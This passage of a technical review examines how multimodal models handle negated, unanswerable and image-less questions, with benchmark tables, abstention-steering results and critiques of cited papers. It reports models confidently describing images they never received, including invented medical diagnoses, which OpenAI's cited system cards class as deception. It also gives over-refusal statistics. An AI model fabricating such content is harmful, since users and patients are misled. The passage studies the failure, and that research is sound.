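A simple model shows what that drop implies. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original questions and u the share of negated questions on which it takes "not" into account. When it ignores "not", it picks the old right answer and is wrong whenever it would previously have been right:

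score on negated questions = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

For Qwen2-VL-72B, the formula gives u ≈ 0.77, which means the model ignored about 23% of the negations if the negated questions were no harder in other ways. When u is below one half, the score falls as a rises. A model that usually ignores "not" answers the original question instead, so the better it is at the original task, the more often it gets the negated question wrong. This explains why medium-sized models in some families scored lower on negated questions than smaller ones. The largest models in those families scored higher again.

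Some small models have since caught up with that 2025 result. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports NegVQA scores of 73.2% for LLaVA-OneVision2-8B and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 51.0% for Qwen3-VL-2B. On the Visibility Benchmark, where some rewordings negate the claim, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models had flip rates of 84% to 89% for new wording, so they evidently understand most simple negations.

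Cai and colleagues told the models to remove the negation, answer the resulting question, and then choose the other option. This helped both InternVL3 models, but Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell from 51.0% to 29.8%, far below chance. That would happen if it often answered the positive question but didn't switch to the other option.

Four solved examples also had mixed effects. On a second test, where negations were implied rather than expressed with words such as "not" or "without", they helped GPT-4o and both Qwen3-VL models but hurt the other three. Having the model write a one-sentence strategy for each type of question, based on a few examples, was more reliable. This raised InternVL3-8B's score on NegVQA from 65.1% to 79.1%. The strategies mostly amount to picking the option that would be wrong without the negation, which works when there are two options but doesn't help with an open question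 such as "What is the dog not carrying?"

### Image encoders and captions with "no"

CLIP, the source of the image encoder in LLaVA, has more trouble with negation than these LMMs do. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and it scores how well a caption fits a picture by comparing their vectors. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested CLIP and similar models by having them choose the correct caption from four. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, report CLIP's accuracy on two versions of this test, one with images from COCO and one with images from VOC2007, another photograph collection:

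| Form of the correct caption | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| "This image includes a dog." | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| "This image includes a dog but not a cat." | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| "This image does not include a cat." | 6.8% | 3.3% |

On purely negative captions, CLIP scores far below the 25% expected from guessing because it rates captions higher when they name something visible. For a picture of a dog, it rates "This image does not include a dog" above the true caption, "This image does not include a cat". Alhamoud and colleagues found that larger versions did no better. Further training on millions of captions with negations raised CLIP's overall score on COCO from 39.2% to 54.4%.

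The encoders do retain some of the necessary information. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe on CLIP's text encoder distinguished ordinary captions from negated ones with at least 99% accuracy. The probe may have detected only the presence of a word such as "no", and not what the word applied to. But shifting the text representations in the direction the probe found also improved image searches. The share of top results that showed the right scene without the excluded object rose from 44.9% to 54.3%.

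Pokhrel and colleagues instead split each caption into what it affirms and what it denies, used CLIP to look for each part separately, and counted evidence of a denied object against the caption. This raised the accuracy of another version of CLIP on COCO from 24.8% to 82.4% without changing the encoders. The method gets its best results by comparing the objects named in all four captions, so it would be less accurate at checking a single statement.

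LMMs such as LLaVA use only CLIP's image encoder, so these scores are not evidence about them. The word "not" in a question goes straight to the language model, so CLIP's text encoder can't cause an LMM to ignore it. Zhang, Su and colleagues suggest the training data as a cause, since only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

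## Multiple-choice questions in which no option is right

In NegVQA, one of the two options was always right. Miyai and colleagues' benchmark, MM-UPD, instead has 2,095 multiple-choice questions that a model should decline because the options or the image don't fit the question. They tested 22 LMMs, and nine of the 17 open ones almost never declined unless the prompt offered a way to do so. Yet those nine correctly answered 63% to 86% of the ordinary versions of the questions, depending on the model and the kind of question.

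### One question, three unsolvable versions

The questions come from MMBench, a general test of LMMs. Miyai and colleagues first discarded the 13% that can be answered without the picture, most of which they found by giving GPT-4 only the text. They then altered the rest in three ways and checked the results by hand. For the beach photograph and the question "What is the dog carrying?", the versions would look like this:

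| Version | Photograph | Options | Right response | Questions in MM-UPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Dog on the beach | ball, stick, shoe, fish | "Ball" | – |
| Missing answer | Dog on the beach | stick, shoe, fish | None of these | 820 |
| Mismatched options | Dog on the beach | happy, sad, angry, calm | None of these | 919 |
| Mismatched image | A bowl of fruit | ball, stick, shoe, fish | The question doesn't fit the image | 356 |

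The last group is the smallest because many questions can be answered for any photograph. For example, the answer to "How many dogs are there?" is zero when the picture shows a bowl of fruit.

Only the version with the mismatched image is an unanswerable visual question in the strict sense. In the other two, the photograph still shows the ball but none of the listed options is right, so the scoring accepts the missing right answer as well as "none of the above". About 83% of MM-UPD therefore tests whether a model checks the options it is given rather than whether it detects missing visual evidence.

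The model answers each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and passes only if it responds correctly every time. With four options, random guessing would pass one question in 256. Dual accuracy requires a pass on both the ordinary version and its unsolvable counterpart. Suppose a model always picks the ball in the ordinary version, rejects the list without the ball every time, and always identifies the wrong photograph, but once picks "happy" from the mismatched options. The item then counts as a success for missing answers and mismatched images but a failure for mismatched options. If the model had picked the fish even once in the ordinary version, it would have failed all three.

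GPT-4o, for example, passed 80.2% of the ordinary questions and 52.3% of those with a missing answer, but it passed both questions in only 45.6% of the pairs. In another 6.7% of pairs, it rejected the list with no right option but failed the ordinary question.

### With and without a way out

The test used three prompt settings. The first gave no indication that the model could decline. The second added an option, either "None of the above" or, for mismatched images, "The image and question are irrelevant". The third added an instruction, such as "If all the options are incorrect, answer F. None of the above." The ordinary questions were changed in the same way, so unlike the hints in the UNK-VQA experiment, the additions did not reveal which questions to reject.

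The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Each cell below gives dual accuracy in percent with no help, with the added option, and with the added instruction.

| Model | Missing answer | Mismatched options | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 / 38.8 / 37.1 | 5.7 / 46.0 / 52.0 | 0.0 / 39.3 / 31.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.5 / 29.4 / 25.9 | 5.5 / 37.0 / 27.1 | 2.5 / 50.6 / 47.8 |
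| CogVLM2-19B | 0.0 / 46.1 / 44.5 | 0.1 / 51.6 / 58.2 | 0.0 / 42.7 / 42.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 50.5 / 29.9 / 55.1 | 48.9 / 22.6 / 61.8 | 55.3 / 50.6 / 72.5 |
| InternVL2-40B | 43.5 / 55.9 / 67.9 | 45.0 / 59.8 / 75.7 | 42.7 / 56.2 / 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2 / 49.0 / 58.5 | 46.1 / 70.0 / 70.4 | 71.1 / 74.7 / 79.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 / 49.0 / 52.3 | 57.7 / 65.8 / 60.5 | 69.1 / 71.9 / 68.3 |
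| GPT-4V | 52.4 / 50.5 / 56.5 | 60.2 / 65.6 / 60.8 | 62.4 / 61.2 / 58.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 / 57.8 / 59.3 | 56.1 / 68.9 / 68.0 | 65.2 / 69.4 / 66.0 |

Without help, a model's score on ordinary MMBench questions correlated only weakly with how often it rejected unsolvable ones (0.07 to 0.22, depending on the kind of question). Miyai and colleagues suggest that the closed models did better because their developers trained them to refuse, while developers of open models compete on benchmarks where every question has an answer. The language model also matters. LLaVA-NeXT-34B and InternVL2-40B came close to the closed models, but much smaller versions trained on the same visual data did not.

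The added option helped most models, but it cut LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score on missing answers from 50.5% to 29.9%. This is probably because the prompt also included a request to reply directly with a letter from the given choices, which Miyai and colleagues say improves ordinary accuracy but reduces abstention. Instructions could also lower small models' scores. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell from 22.2% to 0.1% on missing answers.

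Miyai and colleagues tested whether poor vision caused the errors by stating the answer in the prompt. They told the model that there were three cows and asked it to choose between two, four, eight and "none of the above". GPT-4o usually chose correctly, so its remaining errors probably come from misreading pictures. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL often failed even when given the answer, so better image encoders alone would not fix their errors.

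Those models should then benefit from more reasoning in text, and the two LLaVA models did. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's dual accuracy on missing answers rose from 4.5% to 37.9% when it was asked to think step by step, and to 27.6% when it was asked to reconsider its answer. For InternVL2-8B, step-by-step reasoning made no difference on missing answers and lowered the score on mismatched images from 28.4% to 14.9%. GPT-4o gained almost ten points on missing answers from reconsidering, but it also became more hesitant, and its accuracy on the ordinary questions fell from 80.2% to 69.8%.

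### Finding features for abstention

All these remedies change the prompt. *Dr. No* instead changes the model's internal state while it processes the prompt, to test whether a few identifiable features control the choice between answering and abstaining.

At each layer, LLaVA-1.6 Mistral-7B represents every piece of the prompt as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild h from a small selection of 32,768 patterns, called features. Each feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ and an activation aⱼ, which is zero for most features on any given input:

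h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant. Adding more of dⱼ to h has roughly the effect of turning feature j up. The search for features linked to abstention took three steps:

1. The researchers made 25,000 multiple-choice questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, each with an "Unanswerable" option. Of these, 5,000 had a right answer on the list. The other 20,000 were divided equally between mismatched images, absent objects, false premises and missing answers.
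2. They ran the unmodified model and kept only the unanswerable questions that it rejected and the answerable ones that it got right.
3. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation on the answered questions from its average on the rejected ones. The features with the largest positive differences became the abstention features, and those with the largest negative differences the commitment features.

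At layer 24, the strongest abstention feature had an average activation of 19.9 on rejected questions and 4.5 on answered ones, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. But the activations come from the last position in the prompt, just before the model picks a letter, and the second step kept only questions on which the model then picked the correct letter. The feature may therefore encode the upcoming choice of "Unanswerable" rather than the lack of evidence that makes that choice correct.

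### The gated update

The method then adds a steering vector to h at one layer, for every piece of the prompt, including the image:

h′ = h + g × α × (v_A − v_C)

Here v_A is the sum of the directions of the top three abstention features, each scaled to length one, and v_C is the same for the commitment features. The strength α was 2 for MM-UPD and 5 for UNK-VQA. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on u, the average activation of the abstention features on the current input:

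g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

The threshold τ is halfway between the average values of u for rejected and answered questions, and T is a quarter of the distance between them. An input at the average for rejected questions therefore gets g ≈ 0.88, and one at the average for answered questions gets g ≈ 0.12. The update mostly strengthens an existing tendency to abstain. If a faulty question barely activates the abstention features, the gate stays nearly closed.

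### Steering against prompts and thresholds

The comparison included the abstention prompt that made LLaVA reject almost every UNK-VQA question, and several confidence thresholds chosen using separate validation questions. Every prompt offered the option to abstain. The MM-UPD columns show dual accuracy, and the last column shows the harmonic mean of the two UNK-VQA accuracies, A and B, calculated as 2AB ÷ (A + B). All figures are percentages.

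| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral-7B | Missing answer | Mismatched options | Mismatched image | UNK-VQA: answerable | UNK-VQA: unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Abstention prompt | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Threshold on top probability | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 32.1 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
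| Steering | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |
| Steering and abstention prompt | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 7.6 |

Steering improved on the unmodified model in all three parts of MM-UPD. *Dr. No* says in its text that steering also beat the abstention prompt on all three, but in the published scores the prompt is ahead on missing answers and mismatched options. Averaged over the three parts, steering alone scored 44.4%, the prompt 46.8% and the threshold on top probability 48.1%. Steering combined with the prompt had the highest average, 49.2%, but its confidence interval overlaps heavily with those of the best thresholds.

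Steering was weakest on questions where the right answer was missing from the options. It raised the share of these questions that the model rejected from 32.3% to only 40.9%, while a threshold on top probability raised it to 78.7%. The image, question and options are all related in these cases, so the model has to compare each option with the image. A threshold has an advantage here because removing the right option tends to leave the model less sure of the others. These questions made up a quarter of the unanswerable questions used to find the features, so the weakness isn't due to leaving them out. However, the second step may have removed most of them if the model seldom rejected them.

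On UNK-VQA, steering had the best harmonic mean, though a good score is easier to get than it looks. If the unmodified model had replaced a random 15% of its answers with "Unanswerable", it would have kept 31.9% accuracy on the answerable questions and reached 43.2% on the unanswerable ones, for a harmonic mean of 36.7. The thresholds in the table did about as well, which fits the earlier finding that confidence barely distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA. Steering did better, catching 50.3% of the unanswerable questions, while random refusals that lost as many correct answers would have caught about 44%.

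A much simpler intervention, adding a constant to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, came close. It gave a harmonic mean of 38.0 at the best setting in a sweep on the test questions, but only 36.3 at the setting chosen beforehand. With that option reworded as "The image does not provide enough information", the published accuracies imply a harmonic mean of 38.4 without steering and 36.4 with it. The paper lists these means as 34.8 and 38.4 and concludes that steering helps under every wording, but its accuracies don't support that conclusion for this wording.

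There is better evidence that the chosen features partly control the decision. Replacing them with random features gave a harmonic mean of 35.6 and an MM-UPD average of 38.1%, about the same as with no steering. Turning up only the abstention features gave most of the benefit, while turning down only the commitment features gave much less. The sparse autoencoder may not be essential, since steering with directions taken directly from the model's activations reached 38.2 on UNK-VQA and 40.3% on MM-UPD.

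The newest MM-UPD scores in the study are for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model from 2026:

| Qwen3.5-2B, dual accuracy | Missing answer | Mismatched options | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.7% | 41.4% | 31.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 38.9% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Threshold on entropy | 54.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| Steering | 52.2% | 58.5% | 50.7% |

Steering added 14 to 20 points in every column, far more than for LLaVA. It nearly matched the threshold on missing answers but fell five points short of it on mismatched images, where steering had been the best method for LLaVA. How useful the features are for a given kind of fault therefore seems to depend on the model. The unmodified Qwen3.5-2B also scored lower in all three columns than the older but larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with an added option.

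### What a list of options hides

An explicit abstention option can make a model look much more cautious than it is in ordinary use. CogVLM2 passed none of the missing-answer pairs without the option and 46.1% with it. In MM-UPD, the option and the instruction also specify the type of fault to look for, which someone using an LMM would rarely know in advance. However, CogVLM2's score without the option doesn't prove that it failed to notice the fault, because a list of options implies that one of them is right, and a person sitting an exam might also pick the closest.

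The list of options can also reveal the label. He and Chen trained a probe without the images, and it recognised missing answers with 99.8% accuracy and mismatched options with 98.1%. This is unavoidable for mismatched options, because the text alone shows that "happy" is not something a dog carries. For missing answers it is a design flaw, since a model trained on such items could learn to reject them from the text alone. The probe was at chance on mismatched images, but those are easy to detect once the image is shown, because a randomly chosen photograph usually has nothing to do with the question. The replacement photographs in UNK-VQA, by contrast, closely resemble the originals.

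## Questions asked with no image attached

If an upload fails, an LMM may receive a question about an image without the image. Errors in visual perception can't explain a wrong answer here, because there is no image to misread. The model only has to detect that its input contains only text. Frontier models from 2025 still answered most such questions as if an image were attached.

### How often models describe an image they never received

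Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, define a mirage as a reply that describes visual content when the model has received no image, without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that the image is missing. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and birds. The team sent each question through the developers' APIs without further instructions, so any abstention was unprompted.

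The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included an instruction, common in benchmark tests, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". That instruction implies that visual evidence exists, so it adds a second false premise to the one in the question.

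The models invented specific but inconsistent details. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of 98 people in a crowd.

GPT-5 also judged the replies, but its instructions don't quite match the definition of a mirage. GPT-5 was told to check only whether a reply mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and every other reply counted as a mirage. A refusal to identify someone on privacy grounds would therefore count as one, while an invented description containing "probably" might not.

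Mirages were less common in the companies' chat applications than through the APIs, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to added safeguards. Writing "Number of attachments: 1" before the question removed most of that difference.

### Invented diagnoses

To see what models invent in medicine, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image that was not attached and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were much more common. These included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

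The prompt probably contributed to this skew. The model was told that one image was attached, and asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests that there is something to diagnose. Pathology slides usually exist because a doctor suspected disease, so a model that reproduced the typical case from its training data would often name a disease. The experiment also covers only one model. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 made the opposite error when asked about abnormal findings on a missing chest X-ray, writing a structured report that found nothing wrong. That could be just as harmful to a patient who is ill.

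### Prompts that leave no room to abstain

Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, ran a similar test. Their benchmark has 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs of the same scene. As a control, they removed the photographs and counted how often four open models explicitly said that they couldn't answer without them. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never did. Gemma-4-31B nearly always did on two of the three tasks:

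| Task | Required reply | Gemma's refusals without images |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two views show the same contents? | Exactly "Answer: YES" or "Answer: NO" | 300 of 300 |
| Is object B closer to A or to C? | Exactly "Answer: A" or "Answer: C" | 293 of 300 |
| How many of a given object are there? | "only one integer and no explanation" | 21 of 700 |

Gemma could evidently detect that the images were missing, so its failure to report this on the counting questions needs another explanation. All three prompts demand a fixed format, but only the counting prompt forbids an explanation, which may also discourage abstention. Counts may also be easier to guess, since small numbers are likely to be right. Without images, Gemma still got 34% of the counts right when both views had contained the same objects. The experiment can't separate these two causes because the task and the wording changed together.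 Swapping the last sentences of the prompts would help separate them.

The benchmark's accuracy score penalises models for declining to answer, even when there is no image. Gemma, which handled the missing images best, scored 1.7% on the question about distances, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered every time and scored 63.7%.

OpenAI has run its own version of this test with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, by removing the charts and measuring how often a model attempts an answer. It classes such replies as deception. The rates come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2:

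| Model | Report published | Prompt format | Answered without the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | Not specified | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | Not specified | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | Strict | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | Lenient | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Strict | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Lenient | 54% |

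The low rate for GPT-5 Thinking followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI removed images and other necessary content from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement over o3 was much smaller on AbstentionBench, the text-only test, where abstention recall was 53% compared with o3's 44%. The improvement also may not have carried over fully to other questions with missing images. The 60% average on Phantom-0 included GPT-5, although those tests used different questions and included versions with little or no reasoning.

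Four months later, GPT-5.2 Thinking was about as bad as o3 under strict prompts. OpenAI partly blames instructions such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of abstaining. That fits Gemma's behaviour on the counting questions. But the format explains only part of the change. Under lenient prompts, GPT-5.2 still answered 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1, and the format hardly affected GPT-5.1. The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the prompts may have changed between the two reports.

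OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) both include tests for hallucination and deception, but neither reports a rate for questions asked with no image attached. Instead, both estimate how often the model would mislead people in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The GPT-5.6 estimate excludes conversations with images, so it could not show whether the problem persists.

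### Right answers without the image

A model that answers without an image can still be right, because the question and options often contain clues. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

They report that four frontier models had average mirage scores of 70–80% across six benchmarks. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, they also give the number of correct answers without images, so the score can be recalculated. Each cell below shows accuracy without images, accuracy with images and the mirage score, all in percent.

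| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 / 61.5 / 71 | 43.9 / 65.5 / 67 | 47.9 / 76.0 / 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 / 63.5 / 71 | 49.2 / 65.9 / 75 | 49.6 / 68.0 / 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 / 68.8 / 47 | 37.9 / 77.8 / 49 | 44.6 / 81.0 / 55 |

These scores average 63%. Gemini 3 Pro averages only 50%, and would need about 90% on the other three benchmarks to reach 70% overall. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, images added 36.7 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 32.1% accuracy without them. The counts may come from a different run than the averages.

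Lucky guesses also inflate the mirage score. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing gets about 20% right. Subtracting that 20% from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without images lowers its score from 67% to 52%. Another benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that got 75% of these right with images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them.

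A high mirage score is therefore mainly a criticism of the benchmark. It is little evidence of whether a model is willing to abstain, because the multiple-choice prompts for these three benchmarks included the instruction that it "MUST select exactly one answer". A model can also get a high score without imagining a picture. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the frontier LMMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

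They propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without images. This left 23–26% of the questions in the three benchmarks above. The procedure also discards many sound questions, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% by chance. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The procedure had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the images, and the model may often have given the same wrong answer after seeing them.

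### Does a model told to guess work differently?

Asadi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 the same three benchmarks, but told it that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. If the added instruction made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

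They infer that the model operates in at least two modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text; otherwise, it behaves as though it had an image, which gives it access to patterns it doesn't use when guessing.

The drop is probably real, but simpler explanations could account for it:

- The instruction changed several things at once. It revealed that the image was missing, asked for a guess and asked for a written reason. Any of these could have lowered accuracy.
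- A model asked for a guess may put less effort into its reasoning. Comparing the length of the reasoning under the two prompts would test this.
- If the model sometimes declined to choose once it knew that the image was missing, those replies would count as wrong even though abstaining was the better response.
- The usual prompt may help the model recall the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the dataset, which suggests that it had learned something about the dataset in training. An unusual extra instruction could weaken such recall without switching the model into another mode.

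The experiment used one model and one wording. A better version would vary each part of the instruction separately, for example by asking for a reason without mentioning the missing image. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference that still needs to be tested on the model's internals.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess without it. This result means the check will miss some of those questions.

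### Looking for mirages when the image is there

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to find out whether a model can ignore an image it receives and answer as it would have without one. A model's reply alone can't show this, so they compared its replies with and without the image. They labelled the reply given with the image mirage-like if the reply without it gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model had said without the image that it needed one.

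They reworded each question four times and kept the questions whose label changed with the wording. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations while it had the image. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the reply. Guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis: probe | Ovis: words only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
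| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes detected some information that wasn't apparent from the words, most clearly on VQA-RAD. Elsewhere the margins are sometimes very small, and the Ovis probe for MedXpertQA was trained on only 18 examples. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that uses the image properly will give the same answer with and without it if its guess without the image happened to be right.

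Another kind of probe was trained on the difference between activations with and without the image, and it reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD. This is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on how the model behaves without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms a false internal representation of an image and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the right answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

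PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely (e^1.20, assuming natural logarithms). On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, meaning the question made the right answer about a third less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that text clues can't explain most mirages on VQA-RAD and that false images probably do.

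That doesn't follow directly, because text can lead a model to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one, and a model that says "yes" to most radiology questions can do so without an imagined X-ray. One of Ben-Levi and colleagues' own tests also failed to support the distinction. They used GPT-5-mini to sort the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions by whether a person would need the image, and trained separate probes on the two groups. If each group had mostly one kind of mirage, the separate probes should have worked better, but they scored only 58–61%. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that the questions a person needs an image for may differ from those a model needs one for, and they present the two causes as a hypothesis.

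## Frontier models with and without an explicit invitation to abstain

A strict output format can keep a model from mentioning that an image is missing, but an explicit invitation to abstain makes abstention more likely. In MM-AQA, a 2026 test by Madhusudhan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 1% of the unanswerable exam questions under an ordinary prompt and 42% under a prompt that offered "I don't know" and stressed the consequences of mistakes. Models also lose some correct answers, from almost none to more than a third, depending on the method and the model.

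### Damaged exam questions and documents

Of MM-AQA's 2,079 questions, 553 come from MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with images, and 1,526 come from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents with charts and tables. About 45% of each part is unanswerable because a program removed, obscured or contradicted the evidence. On an exam question, the program might black out at least 70% of the image or rewrite the question to be about something the image doesn't show. On a document, it might hide half of the relevant pages and crop the rest, change the numbers, or add a note that contradicts a figure.

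Two LMMs then judged each altered item without seeing the original. Items that both models called unanswerable entered the dataset. If both called an item answerable, the program tried another alteration, up to five times. When the models disagreed, a person decided. Three experts also reviewed 200 items from each part, and Madhusudhan and colleagues report that 98% of the unanswerable items in this sample passed.

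Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge a circularity, because the checking models came from the same family as models they later tested. This overlap probably made the test easier, since the dataset excluded any question that fooled both checkers, so it can't explain why the tested models abstained so rarely. The overlap also suggests that related models can recognise many of these questions as unanswerable when asked to check them.

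### A prompt that warns of consequences

The ordinary prompt included the sentence "If you can clearly answer the question, give a direct answer" and did not mention abstaining. The warning prompt added that wrong answers could do extreme harm and that its writer would go to prison for them. It told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure. These are the shares of the 253 unanswerable exam questions on which each model abstained:

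| Model | Ordinary prompt | Warning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4% | 18% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues report that the warning cost one to five points of accuracy on answerable questions. For the documents, the published figures also imply an over-refusal rate:

| Model | Prompt | Answerable: correct | Abstention recall | Over-refusal |
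|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary | 67.3% | 17.0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Warning | 64.6% | 71.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 62.9% | 2.0% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Warning | 61.2% | 53.5% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Ordinary | 58.2% | 3.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Warning | 59.8% | 37.9% | 7% |

The warning made Claude refuse about 64 more of the answerable questions, but its total correct answers fell by only about 23, so most of the extra refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues write that the models still answered most unanswerable questions under the warning, but on the documents only Qwen did.

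Claude's higher recall on documents under the ordinary prompt may be partly due to the question format. The exam questions came with answer options, which imply that one is right, while the document questions had no options. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest instead that a document's formatting sometimes shows that something is missing.

### An invitation without threats

The warning prompt both permits abstention and raises the stakes, so MM-AQA can't show which of the two mattered. *TRAPSBench* used a plainer instruction, to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. It tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of simulated videos and questions. In the unanswerable item of each pair, a wall hides the outcome, the clip stops too early, or the question asks for something the video can't show.

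| Model | Correct on answerable, without → with invitation | Abstention recall | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% → 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% → 68% | 35% → 71% | 1.5% → 5.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 69% → 70% | 9% → 57% | 0.4% → 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% → 71% | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% |
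| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

Threats are evidently unnecessary to get models to abstain. For the larger models, the invitation raised recall by 28 to 53 points with almost no loss of correct answers. This may be partly because these pairs are unusually clear-cut, since the answerable clip shows the outcome and the simulated scenes contain little else. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, also improved, but it refused a quarter of the answerable questions.

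### Stated confidence and step-by-step reasoning

Madhusudhan and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. On the documents, with the ordinary prompt, this raised GPT-5's recall from 2.0% to 58.6% and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by about one point. This result was slightly better than the one with the warning, even though the prompt didn't tell GPT-5 that it could decline. Claude's recall rose from 17.0% to 52.8%, but Qwen's reached only 13.6%.

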